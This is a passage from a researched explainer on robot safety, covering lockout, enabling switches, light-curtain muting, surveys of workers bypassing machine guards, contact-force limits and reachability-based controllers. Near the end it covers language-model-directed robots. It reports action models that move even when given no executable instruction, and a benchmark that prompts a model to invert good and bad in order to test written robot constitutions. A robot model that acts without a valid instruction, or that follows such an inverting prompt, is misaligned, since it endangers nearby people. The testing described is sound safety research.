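The alternative is to check the inside of the cell with sensors and block a restart while they detect anything. A scanner or pressure mat can do this well if the floor is normally bare, but in the box-stacking cell a half-full pallet stands there for most of the shift. If the engineer includes the pallet's position in the protective field, the robot can't restart while the pallet is there. Cutting that position out of the field allows a restart, but the scanner then ignores a person standing on the pallet.

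The man who died at the Ottogi plant was tidying goods on a pallet. A scanner inside the cell might not have prevented that restart, depending on where its field ended and where he stood. Axelent, which makes machine guards, says people sometimes overlook that light curtains and scanners monitor only a single plane. An overhead sensor could cover the space above the pallet, though it would have to tell a person from a growing stack of boxes.

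### Locking the power off

Lockout protects workers without relying on sensors to detect them. Before going in, a worker switches off the robot's power supply and locks the switch with a personal padlock. Nobody else has the key, so nobody can restart the robot until that worker comes out and removes the lock. If four people go in, each puts a padlock on the switch. It protects even a person lying behind a pallet in dark clothing, and it doesn't rely on a colleague remembering who went where.

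Locking out the power would have prevented several deaths that Layne describes. In one, an injection moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools left behind after maintenance. In another, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it became active again and crushed him. In all these cases the robot still had power. Layne concludes that the most effective protection around traditional robots is to respect the guarded area and to shut down and lock out the power for non-routine work. The Korean data include 13 accidents caused by somebody else operating the machine, and a padlock is a good defence against that too.

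A safety specialist quoted in SOE's *Safety first*, a trade article, says people rely far too much on interlocks and emergency stops instead of cutting off the power. The article also describes a supervisor who looked through the flap of a mixing machine after cleaning and knocked a metal cover out of place. This triggered a proximity switch, which closed the flap on him. The switch worked, but the power should have been off while he was looking through the flap.

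Lockout fails mainly because people skip it. If locking out and restarting the box-stacking robot takes five minutes, and picking up a fallen box takes 20 seconds, then following the procedure for ten fallen boxes a shift adds 50 minutes to about three minutes of work. Switching off the main supply also doesn't remove every danger, since an arm can sag under its own weight and a gripper may still hold compressed air.

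Some jobs can't be done with the power off. The employee in the 2018 accident wanted to know whether a sensor adjustment had worked, and could only find out while the robot was moving.

### Moving the arm with somebody beside it

For such jobs, robots have a teaching mode. The gate may stay open, but the arm moves slowly, usually at no more than 250 mm/s, and only while the worker holds an enabling switch on the handheld unit. The switch has three positions, and the arm can move only in the middle one, so it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard. The third position is there because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of letting go.

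A person in open space can usually step away from an arm moving at 250 mm/s, but near a wall or a post the margin is much smaller. If the worker takes half a second to notice the danger and release the switch, the arm travels another 18 cm before it stops, given the cell's reaction time of 0.2 s and its braking rate. If the arm is already 10 cm from the worker's chest and there is a post behind them, it will crush them even though it was moving slowly and the switch worked.

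The switch also mainly protects the person holding it. A colleague on the far side of the arm has no switch, and the person holding it may not see them. According to Posch, Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over a safety fence in 1981 to repair a robot and accidentally set it moving in manual mode. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would cut the power, and could not help him.

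Careful users also face a problem, because some faults appear only at full speed, such as a gripper dropping boxes on a fast turn. The engineer can allow full speed with a person inside the cell, which is dangerous, or forbid it, which leaves the worker no approved way to see the fault up close. If it is forbidden, the worker may jam the enabling switch in its middle position or ask a colleague to run the cell in automatic mode.

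### Letting pallets through

Muting disables the light curtain while a pallet passes. In one common arrangement, two sensors stand far enough apart along the conveyor that a pallet covers both at once but a walking person doesn't. If both detect something in the right order and within a set time, the controller ignores the curtain until the pallet has passed.

A pallet 1.2 m long on a conveyor moving at 0.2 m/s takes 6 s to pass. With twelve pallets an hour, the light curtain is off for 72 s, or 2% of the time. If the engineer limits muting to exactly 6 s, any pallet that slips or slows down will stop the robot. A limit of 30 s avoids this, but a stuck pallet then leaves the curtain off for up to half a minute, and a person needs only a second or so to walk in. A full pallet blocks most of the opening, but an empty one blocks almost none of it because it is only about 15 cm high.

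NHP Electrical's *Guidance for Light Curtains & Laser Scanners* (2018), from an Australian supplier, reports that muting sensors are commonly mounted incorrectly, which makes operators more likely to mute the curtain by accident. The Australian standard it recommends gives sensor positions and timing sequences for the usual arrangements. Even with correct timing, somebody could still walk in beside a pallet, and a narrower opening would do more to prevent that than another timing rule.

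These exceptions also multiply the cases that a designer has to check. The original five yes-or-no conditions gave 32 combinations. If the robot can be in automatic, teaching or locked-out mode, and muting can be on or off, there are 32 × 3 × 2 = 192 combinations. Many of them can't occur or are harmless, but somebody has to work out which ones.

### How often people bypass safeguards

The best-known study of bypassing comes from Germany's statutory accident insurers, which inspect workplaces as well as paying for injuries. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) analysed 940 short questionnaires about metalworking firms, filled in mostly by inspectors and safety specialists. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports that survey's split between temporary and permanent bypassing. The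 insurers' umbrella body, DGUV, ran a second survey across all industries between 2020 and 2022 and published it as *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024).

| | 2004 survey | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| What they estimated | Share of safeguards bypassed | Share of machines with a bypassed safeguard |
| Temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Permanently | 14% | 10% |
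| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The two surveys asked about different things in different industries, so the drop of ten percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that bypassing declined. In the later survey, the figure for woodworking and metalworking alone was 39.6%. Most respondents (57%) did believe that bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years.

All these figures are estimates by people who had an interest in the subject, and none is specific to robots. The later survey recruited partly through social media and safety events, which may have attracted people who had seen a lot of bypassing, but workers also have good reason to hide it from a safety specialist. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a small study of computer-controlled machine tools commissioned by the UK workplace safety regulator (HSE), also suggests that bypassing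 is common, since managers and operators regarded it as normal. Supervisors and managers often ignored it, according to *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*.

The German insurers also examined 202 actual cases, which are better evidence of how people bypass safety devices. People usually bypassed the switch on a guard or gate. Many of these switches have a separate metal tongue, mounted on the gate, that slides into the switch when the gate closes. A worker who puts a spare tongue in the switch can leave the gate open while the controller still registers it as shut. Bypassing took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases required no special tool or key. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown how to do it.

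More than half of the 202 machines dated from 1995 or later, so they were not all old machines that had never been modernised. They had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though Apfeld and colleagues caution that bypassing was not necessarily the only cause. For Germany, EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed safeguards.

### How a cautious design becomes a permissive one

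Workers often bypass a safeguard for one awkward task and then leave it bypassed. In 69% of the German cases where someone had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, it was still out of action during automatic running. A gate switch that is too strict for a ten-minute adjustment can therefore stay bypassed for the rest of the week, leaving workers unprotected.

The sensor example from earlier shows how little bypassing this takes. With a cautious threshold of 0 the sensor misses 0.13% of people, and with a more permissive 1.5 it misses 6.7%. Let m be the share of people that a working sensor misses, and b the share of the time that it is bypassed. A bypassed sensor misses everybody, so

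share of people missed = m(1 − b) + b

If nobody bypasses the permissive sensor, the cautious one misses more people than the permissive one once b, the share of time the cautious sensor is bypassed, exceeds about 6.6%, or about half an hour in an eight-hour shift. If the cautious sensor is bypassed for a tenth of the time, it misses about 10% of people.

This assumes that people are equally likely to approach whether or not the sensor is on. Somebody who has just disabled a sensor may take more care, but a colleague who doesn't know it is off may take less. In the 202 German cases, 5% of operators didn't know that a safeguard on their machine had been bypassed. People will also sometimes bypass the permissive sensor, so the cautious design loses its advantage if it leads to at least about seven percentage points more bypassing.

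False stops have had this kind of effect. Optima's *Safety Scanner Issues and EN999* describes a customer whose laser scanner kept stopping a machine for no good reason. As a temporary measure, somebody had put up a plastic chain and told operators not to cross it while the machine was running. The scanner was displaying a code that meant its front screen needed cleaning. After the engineer cleaned the screen, the scanner showed no faults. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, an engineer's article (Tomei, 2012), reports at least two machines that protective devices had made unusable.

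### Other reasons for bypassing

False stops are probably not the main reason people bypass safeguards, however. If they were, people would mostly bypass light curtains and scanners, which react to drifting plastic and stray boxes, but in both German surveys people bypassed these less than other safeguards. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards such as interlocked gates, while only 15% said this of protective devices such as light barriers and pressure mats. DGUV explains that workers generally find such devices less of a hindrance. Workers have to open and close a gate every time, while a light curtain doesn't interrupt work until somebody crosses it. Gate switches are also easier to bypass, which may account for part of the difference.

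In the first survey, faster work, time pressure and higher output made up 43% of the reasons people gave for bypassing. This may have included time lost to false stops, but the questionnaire didn't separate that from the time it takes to open a gate. In the cases that inspectors examined, about a quarter of the respondents said that bypassing sped up the work, and roughly as many mentioned a better view of it, which a guard can block without ever causing a false stop.

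Of the machines on which people had bypassed a safeguard for automatic running or setting up, 30 to 40% offered no safe alternative for doing the work. In the later survey, respondents most often linked bypassing to troubleshooting and clearing faults (63%), followed by setting up (52%) and repair (51%). KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), from the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, likewise attributes bypassing to machines that lack safe solutions for these tasks. Much the same tasks recur in the accident records.

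Some motives for bypassing have little to do with the design. Nearly a third of the operators in the German cases thought their machine needed no safeguard at all, and 14% of respondents said that the firm expected operators to bypass the safeguard. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger caused by bypassing at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because somebody who has worked a thousand times without an injury concludes that there will never be one. An operator may go years without an injury even if bypassing kills somebody in the industry every month.

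Convenience can be enough reason for a worker to bypass a safeguard. According to Posch, the worker who died against a safety pole in 1984 had crossed a safety rail, instead of using its interlocked gate, to clean up scrap metal. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, so ignorance of robots in general does little to explain why he crossed the rail.

### What reduces bypassing

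When DGUV asked what prevents bypassing, 72% of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect tampering. A clear commitment by management came next at 67%, ahead of safeguards that are harder to bypass (54%) and safeguards that are easier to use (42%). These figures reflect respondents' opinions, as the survey did not test whether any of the measures work.

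Where managers tolerated bypassing at least sometimes, it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% where they did not. In the first group, 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by bypassing, compared with 18% in the second. Firm size may explain part of the difference. Firms with fewer than 50 employees had more bypassing than large ones and tolerated it more, and they may have older machines or fewer people to maintain them.

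Making a switch harder to fool does not remove workers' reasons for bypassing it. A coded switch that accepts only its own tongue cannot be fooled with a spare one, but a worker with a reason to get in can still climb the fence, as Urada did. The controller could also check for signs of bypassing, such as a gate switch that has not opened once while the box-stacking arm has delivered twenty pallets that somebody must have entered to collect. But this check is another rule, which can also be wrong.

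Apfeld and colleagues put more weight on removing the reasons people bypass safeguards. They recommend a better view of the process, easier fault-finding and, where necessary, an additional operating mode for the work that people now do by bypassing. They also want firms to consult operators before buying a machine, which firms had not done in more than half of the cases. When a worker bypasses a safeguard with a spare metal tongue, the robot usually runs at full speed. An extra mode is also an exception to the rules and can go wrong, but an engineer can at least limit the robot's speed in it and require an enabling switch.

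In the box-stacking cell, an engineer might start by finding out why people go in. If most visits are to pick up fallen boxes, a better guide rail on the conveyor might keep the boxes from falling. A hatch near the pick-up point, placed so that a hand can't reach the arm, would let someone outside retrieve any boxes that still fall. A window or camera would let a technician watch the gripper at full speed with the gate shut.

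## Limiting harm without relying on detection

A guide rail that keeps boxes from falling protects workers whether or not a sensor detects them. Engineers can provide the same kind of protection on a larger scale by fencing off the robot's arm or making it too weak to hurt anyone. A newer method still uses sensors, but the controller calculates everywhere a person could get to instead of matching each sensor reading to an action. All of these methods depend on some assumptions about people, but fewer than a list of rules does.

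### Keeping people out with a fence

A closed fence doesn't have to detect anyone, so it causes no false stops or missed detections. It protects people equally well whether they are running, crouching or wearing dark trousers. The fence around the box-stacking cell has to stand beyond the arm's reach and be strong enough to hold a box that flies out of the gripper. Its gaps must be too small to reach through and its top too high to reach over. If it meets these conditions, no moving part can touch anybody outside, whatever the robot's program does.

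A fence's guarantee doesn't cover its openings or anyone already inside. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate or easily bypassed guards and interlocks among the main causes of the 77 robot accidents in OSHA's serious-injury reports. A fence removes the choice between false stops and missed detections along its closed sides, but the designer still has to make that choice at the gate and the pallet opening.

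A fence around a strong arm can take up less floor space than a scanner's protective field. A square fence with sides of 4 m leaves half a metre beyond the box-stacking arm's 1.5 m reach and encloses 16 m². The scanner's protective field for the same arm at full speed covers 28.7 m². However, people can still walk through the scanner's field, although doing so stops the arm, while the fenced floor can't be used for anything else.

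A fence has a larger drawback when people and the robot have to share the work. Suppose the motor factory's robot had stood behind a fence, and workers had visited every 12 to 15 minutes, stopping it for one minute each time. Production would have taken about 7% to 8% longer, slightly less than the 9% that Kim and colleagues calculated for their learned monitor. With three-minute visits, production would have taken 20% to 25% longer. A fence therefore suits work that needs only short or rare visits.

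A fence is also hard to move when the product changes. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of contact limits, notes that robots designed to work beside people appeal particularly to smaller firms, which make short runs of many products. Such firms can sometimes keep the fence by adding a turntable with a wall across the middle. A worker loads one half while the robot works on the other, so only the turntable moves near the worker, and it can be slow and weak.

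### Where the limits on contact come from

*Power and force limiting* lets a moving arm touch people but caps its speed, force and energy to keep the contact below set thresholds. Pressure is force divided by the area of skin it acts on, so a corner produces more pressure than a flat surface pushing equally hard. Energy determines how far a blow compresses the body before the arm and the body part move together.

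ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification behind the separation formula, bases these thresholds on the onset of pain. The reasoning is that contact too gentle to hurt won't cause injury. Its pressure limits come from the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a small probe against 29 body locations on 100 healthy adults until each person reported pain. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification at least doubles the limits. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO copied all of this unchanged into its 2025 robot standard.

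The limits for impacts and for blunt surfaces had a weaker basis because ISO had estimated them from published literature. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) set out to replace these estimates with measurements on 112 volunteers. For sustained pressure, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the body at about 1 mm a second. When the pressure became slightly painful, the volunteer pressed a handheld switch that made the probe spring back. For impacts, a pendulum struck the volunteer a little faster each time until they said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

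The table gives some of the force limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed for blunt contact.

| Place on the body | Sustained pressure | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Thigh | 140 N | 200 N |
| Palm | 150 N | 330 N |

Even an arm in ISO's weakest class, which may press with up to 50 N, could exceed the proposed limit for the jaw. A single multiplier for short contacts also seems too simple. In the table, the palm tolerates more than twice as much force in an impact as under sustained pressure, but the breastbone tolerates only about 1.4 times as much.

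### How far to trust the limits

Limits based on the onset of pain can still allow contact that hurts most people. Behrens and colleagues set each limit at the 75th percentile of people's pain thresholds, following ISO's practice for its pressure limits, so three quarters of people start to feel pain at or below the limit. The calculation also assumes a workforce that is 70% male, although women felt pain at lower forces than men in many parts of the body. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (2026) cites evidence that obese people also have significantly lower thresholds.

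The Mainz pressure figures may also be too high. Behrens and colleagues retested eleven people with the same kind of probe, and the Mainz thresholds were on average about 2.8 times theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz figure was 335 N/cm² and theirs was 49 N/cm². They point out that 335 N/cm² should correspond to a force of roughly 335 N, yet the Mainz researchers reported only 36 N. Eleven people is a small sample, but a separate study of 90 men found thresholds much closer to the lower figures. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) also reports that pain began below the ISO limits.

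These errors probably matter more for comfort than for injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling from blunt contact starts at about three times the load at which pain starts, and none of their volunteers was injured, even slightly. They suggest that future standards might allow loads somewhat above the onset of pain, because the present limits make robots slow. But few researchers have measured the load at which injury starts in living people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers struck pig skin instead, varying the mass, speed and shape of the striking object.

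### From a pain limit to a speed limit

A controller can't measure pain, but it can limit the arm's speed. Zanella and colleagues derive one from the other by treating the body as a spring between two masses. If F is the force limit and k the stiffness of the flesh, the spring may store at most U = F²/2k of energy. The fastest permitted speed at contact is then

v = √(2U/μ), where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

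Here m_R is the part of the robot's mass involved in the collision, and m_H is the corresponding mass for the person. A hand counts as 0.6 kg because it flies back when hit, while a thigh counts as 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg away.

If the hand is against a table, it can't move back, so m_H in the formula becomes infinite and μ equals the robot's whole mass. The next table applies this to a blunt blow to the hand, for which the energy limit is 0.49 J.

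| Moving mass of the robot | Fastest speed, hand free | Fastest speed, hand clamped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 1.4 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| 200 kg | 1.3 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

The robot's mass makes little difference when it hits a free hand, because the hand moves out of the way before it absorbs much energy. But if the hand is clamped, the heavy arm has to move at about a twentieth of the box-stacking arm's top speed. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019) describes clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries from industrial robots, so designers can't dismiss clamping as rare. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limits for sustained contact but doesn't change its formula for a person who can't recoil. They recommend doing both, which would halve the clamped speeds in the table.

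The energy limit also covers only the first moment of contact. If the motors keep pushing after that, an arm that can lift 100 kg can press on a trapped palm with about 1,000 N, well above the proposed limit of 150 N. The controller therefore has to detect the contact and either stop the motors from pushing or back the arm away.

### Heavy loads and sharp tools

Slowing down doesn't make a heavy robot harmless at any useful speed. At 0.25 m/s, the usual limit when somebody is teaching a robot, 200 kg of metal and cargo carries 6.25 J, about four times the blunt limit for the chest. The free-hand figure of 1.3 m/s isn't safe either, because the arm would still carry about 160 J after knocking the hand aside, enough to push the person over or trap them against a wall, where the clamped limit applies.

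The method also fails for sharp tools, because the same energy does more damage when it acts on less skin. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle, which can produce a pressure of more than 1,000 N/cm² and a sharp pain, with a foam ball that delivers the same energy but stays below 50 N/cm² and may not hurt at all. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) combines ISO's limits with results from tests on skin to derive separate limits for blunt and sharp robot parts.

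| Body part | Blunt part | Edge, person free to move | Edge, person clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.02 J |

An edge that traps a hand is allowed only about a twenty-fifth of the energy of a blunt part, so even a 4 kg arm would have to slow to 0.1 m/s. The comparison isn't exact, because the blunt limits concern pain and most of the edge limits concern skin damage.

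Hamrikova and colleagues describe tests in which the German Aerospace Center used a lightweight robot to drive tools such as a knife and a screwdriver into lamb tissue and artificial skin. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. When force and speed limits were active, the researchers observed no injuries. But they concluded that such a robot is safe only if its tools have no sharp edges, which rules out many jobs people want robots to do.

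A force limit can also fail when nobody has properly assessed the application. At a chess tournament in Moscow, a robot broke a seven-year-old's finger. According to Hamrikova and colleagues, the supplier said the arm had a force-limiting mode and should have stopped on contact. The gripper was rigid, the installation had no sensors to detect people, and nobody had designed it for a child's unpredictable movements. The pain limits come from tests on adults, so they would have been a poor guide for a child's finger.

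### The energy check in the motor factory

Kim and colleagues compared the energy of their soldering robot's arms with Thumm and colleagues' limits for blunt contact. At the reduced speed for the outer zone (70% of normal), the tip of the more energetic arm carried at most 0.295 J. This is 60% of the limit for the hand and 18% of the limit for the chest, but 2.7 times the limit for the face.

Because energy grows with the square of speed, meeting the face limit would require

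0.70 × √(0.11/0.295) ≈ 0.43

or about 43% of normal speed. Kim and colleagues say that anyone could make this change in the settings without retraining the monitor, but they kept 70% for the factory run. They thought contact with the face unlikely because the arms' tips stayed between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, lower than the head of an average standing person. A worker who bends down to look at a motor, however, brings their face to about that height.

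The check also depends on detection. If the monitor failed to detect someone, the robot would not slow down, and its tip could strike the person's hand at full speed with about 0.60 J, which is over the limit for the hand.

The calculation assumes that the contact is blunt and that the person can move away, but one of the arms held a soldering iron. If its tip counts as an edge and traps a hand against the worktable, the limit is 0.02 J. The less energetic arm carried 0.167 J, about eight times the limit, and the other arm carried about fifteen times the limit. No energy limit covers burns. The robot was supposed to stop before anyone's hand got that close, but stopping also relied on the monitor.

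### The price of assuming the worst

A robot arm that always stays below the lowest limit that could apply doesn't need to detect anyone. This avoids the tradeoff between false stops and missed detections, but the robot works slowly even when the building is empty. Zanella and colleagues observe that a robot could trivially satisfy the standards by staying switched off.

Most factories reportedly assume that the arm could hit the most vulnerable part of the body, partly because systems that recognise body parts aren't reliable enough and partly because small firms prefer simpler equipment. A controller that could identify the nearby body part could let the arm move faster near a chest than near a face. But if it misidentified a face as a hand, it would allow more than four times the energy that is safe for a face, so the extra speed would come with a new risk from failed detection.

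Modelling the robot's mechanics more accurately can recover some of the lost speed. ISO estimates the robot's effective mass in a collision as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. Zanella and colleagues explain that the true figure depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. The estimate is often too high, which slows the robot unnecessarily, but in some postures it is too low, which permits a harder impact than intended.

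An arm swinging past somebody puts little of its energy into moving towards them. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) describes a controller that limits only the energy directed at the expected point of contact. With it, the arm's tip reached a peak speed about four times as high as under a limit on total energy. But the controller needs the direction of the contact in advance, and it wouldn't give a second person on the other side the same protection.

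Even when the arm moves very slowly, the calculation depends on an assumption about how fast the person moves, because the formula uses the speed at which the two approach each other. If the arm moves at 0.4 m/s and somebody swings a hand into it at 1.6 m/s, they collide at 2 m/s, five times the arm's speed. The energy is then 25 times what a designer who assumed the hand was still would have allowed for.

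### Keeping a way to stop

The third approach requires the controller to prove, before each small movement, that the arm can still stop in time. A person's *reachable set* is every position that any part of their body could occupy within a given time. If a worker's hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s, it will be within 16 cm of its starting point after 0.1 s and within 80 cm after 0.5 s. The volume of that sphere grows with the cube of the time, so it is 125 times as large at 0.5 s as at 0.1 s. The robot also has a reachable set, which is much smaller because the arm's planned path is known. If the two sets don't overlap, no contact is possible in that time, whatever the worker does.

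Thumm and colleagues built a controller called SARA shield on this idea. On their test arm it repeated the following steps about 167 times a second:

1. Plan the next tiny step of the robot's task.
2. Add a complete braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to rest from the end of that step.
3. Calculate the reachable sets of the arm and of every part of the person's body for the whole of that time.
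4. Check that the sets don't overlap or, where they do, that the arm's energy would be below the limit for that body part.
5. If the check succeeds, take the step and store the braking manoeuvre. If it fails, carry out the braking manoeuvre stored last time.

The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and takes a new step only if the controller has already verified a way to stop from the end of that step. If a check fails, the controller can use the stop it verified in the previous cycle, so it doesn't have to find a safe movement in a hurry. At 1.5 m/s, an arm would travel only 9 mm between checks.

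This guarantees only that the arm will be at rest, or below the energy limit, when contact happens. It doesn't prove that nobody will touch the robot. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" if somebody ran into it, and the answer is nothing. The guarantee is much weaker than "the robot kills nobody", but it concerns the arm's own movement, which the controller can check in advance.

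Step 4 must also check whether the person could get trapped. SARA shield treats trapping as possible if the person's reachable set touches both the arm and something solid, such as a table. It rules trapping out if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. It makes the same check for a hand caught between two parts of the arm. If two hands could lie on top of each other, it adds their thicknesses.

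### What Thumm and colleagues measured

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a robot's workplace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. The robot stood still during the recordings. They then simulated how much of its own task the robot would have completed under different safety methods, compared with running at full speed and ignoring the people. The figures are for a robot with a blunt tool.

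| Method | Share of task completed | Proved safe under the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop as late as possible, but before any contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the robot's mass, treating people as stationary | 83.4% | No |
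| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

Most of SARA shield's advantage over late stopping in simulation comes from allowing gentle contact, which raises the share from 59.2% to 82.3%. Separating free contact from clamping adds another ten points. When a person worked beside the real robot, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the task and late stopping 55.9%, so the simulated results seem fairly close to the real ones.

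The 6.8% figure for the fixed zone makes ordinary safeguards look worse than they usually are. The tasks kept somebody next to the robot almost all the time, which is the hardest case for a stop zone. In a cell that people approach ten times an hour for a few seconds each time, the gap would be far smaller.

To test the energy limits, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm against a force-measuring device, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. No measurement exceeded its limit. However, they had entered the person's position by hand, so the test did not check whether the robot could locate a person. In a second test the arm struck a pendulum, which never swung high enough to indicate more energy than the limit. This is weaker evidence, because a pendulum absorbs only part of the arm's energy. The lightest pendulum would absorb about two thirds even in a perfectly elastic collision.

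### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if the sensors measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, which is far more precise than a typical factory scanner. The controller also needs a map of every solid object that could trap somebody. If a worker leaves a pallet beside the arm and it isn't on the map, a contact that the controller classed as free could clamp a person against the pallet.

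Another assumption is that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, the usual walking speed, although a reaching hand can be faster. Thumm and colleagues also assume that nobody moves into the arm in a way that makes the collision faster than the arm's own speed, so the proof doesn't cover a worker who swings a hand into a slow arm.

Choosing these bounds still means trading one error against the other. If the engineer assumes that people can move at 3 m/s, the reachable sets grow and the arm stops more often for people who were never going to touch it. With a bound of 1 m/s, the arm would stop less often, but the proof would not cover many ordinary movements. Like other zones that move with the arm, the method still causes fewer unnecessary stops than a fixed zone. An engineer can also directly test a bound such as "no hand moves faster than 2 m/s", which is harder with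 an assumption implicit in the shape of a zone.

Heavy robots gain less from being allowed to make gentle contact. The box-stacking arm would have to slow to 0.07 m/s before touching a clamped hand. Braking to that speed takes 0.29 s, only 0.01 s less than a complete stop. The arm therefore still needs a stopping distance, which changes with the positions and movements of the arm and the person.

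The most serious gap is a person the sensors don't detect at all. The controller calculates no reachable set for that person, so every check can pass while the arm moves towards them. An engineer can address this by treating every place the sensors don't cover as occupied. But if a stack of boxes hides a space 0.8 m from the arm's path, a worker assumed to be there could reach the path in half a second. The box-stacking arm would then have to slow down every time it passed, until somebody moved the stack or installed a sensor that covered the space behind it.

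## Robots directed by language models, and robots that cannot simply stop

The designer of the box-stacking arm knew its one job when writing the rules. Newer robots take orders in ordinary words, such as "tidy up around the conveyor", and a language model chooses the steps. Nobody can list in advance every order, room and object such a robot will meet, so designers have gone back to general rules in plain language, such as "do not harm people", which other engineers have to translate into zones and thresholds.

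### From an order to a movement

A robot directed by language models usually uses two of them. The planner is a vision-language model, a program trained on text and images, which takes the order and the camera pictures and writes out a series of steps. A vision-language-action model then turns each step into motor commands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner of this kind from the AI company Google DeepMind, which uses video of the robot working to judge when one step is finished and the next can start.

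A language-model planner has much more information than a light beam provides. It could respond differently to a box on the conveyor and a box in somebody's hands, which the Goseong robot's sensor may not have been able to tell apart.

But planners can be imprecise about time. When Google DeepMind tested its planner on finding the moment in a video when something happens, the answers were off by 0.96 s on average. A person walks about 1.5 m in that time, which is the depth of the box-stacking arm's protective field.

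Hansen and Xu report that the planner halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. A floor scanner follows the same rule, but Google DeepMind doesn't offer its planner as a replacement for one. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), says users should not rely on the planner for work in which a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in an earlier version as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

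The action model can also cause problems. An ordinary robot cell keeps the arm still until every condition for starting is met. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained action models and found that all of them moved by default, even when they had no instruction they could carry out. Adding a sentence to the prompt did not keep them still.

### Robot constitutions

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried to produce better written rules automatically. They call a set of such rules a constitution. It goes into the model's prompt, and the model then judges whether each instruction would break it. They generated many of their rules as follows:

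1. Take a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. Have a model suggest a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, and have an image generator add it to the picture.
3. Have the model write harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene.
4. Have it write a rule that would prevent the harmful ones.
5. Go through the resulting rules and keep each one only if it neither repeats nor conflicts with those already kept.

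A language model also revised the rules, automating McCarthy's game of thinking up another exception. It invented a situation in which a rule gave the wrong result, wrote an amendment to deal with it, and repeated the process. For example, a robot that strictly followed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the model added a clause about minimising harm.

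Sermanet and colleagues tested the rules with the ASIMOV benchmark, which they built from such pictures, US hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. The model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of answers that match human judgements. In a second version, they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. This shows how much the written rules contribute when the model's own judgement can't be trusted.

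| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Normal score | Score with good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
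| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The last constitution had the best average score of the 339 that Sermanet and colleagues compared. It is about as long as a short novel, yet in normal use it scored slightly lower than a two-line constitution about a good person. It scored higher only when the model's own judgement had been reversed. So in normal use, most of the score comes from what the model already knows rather than from the rules.

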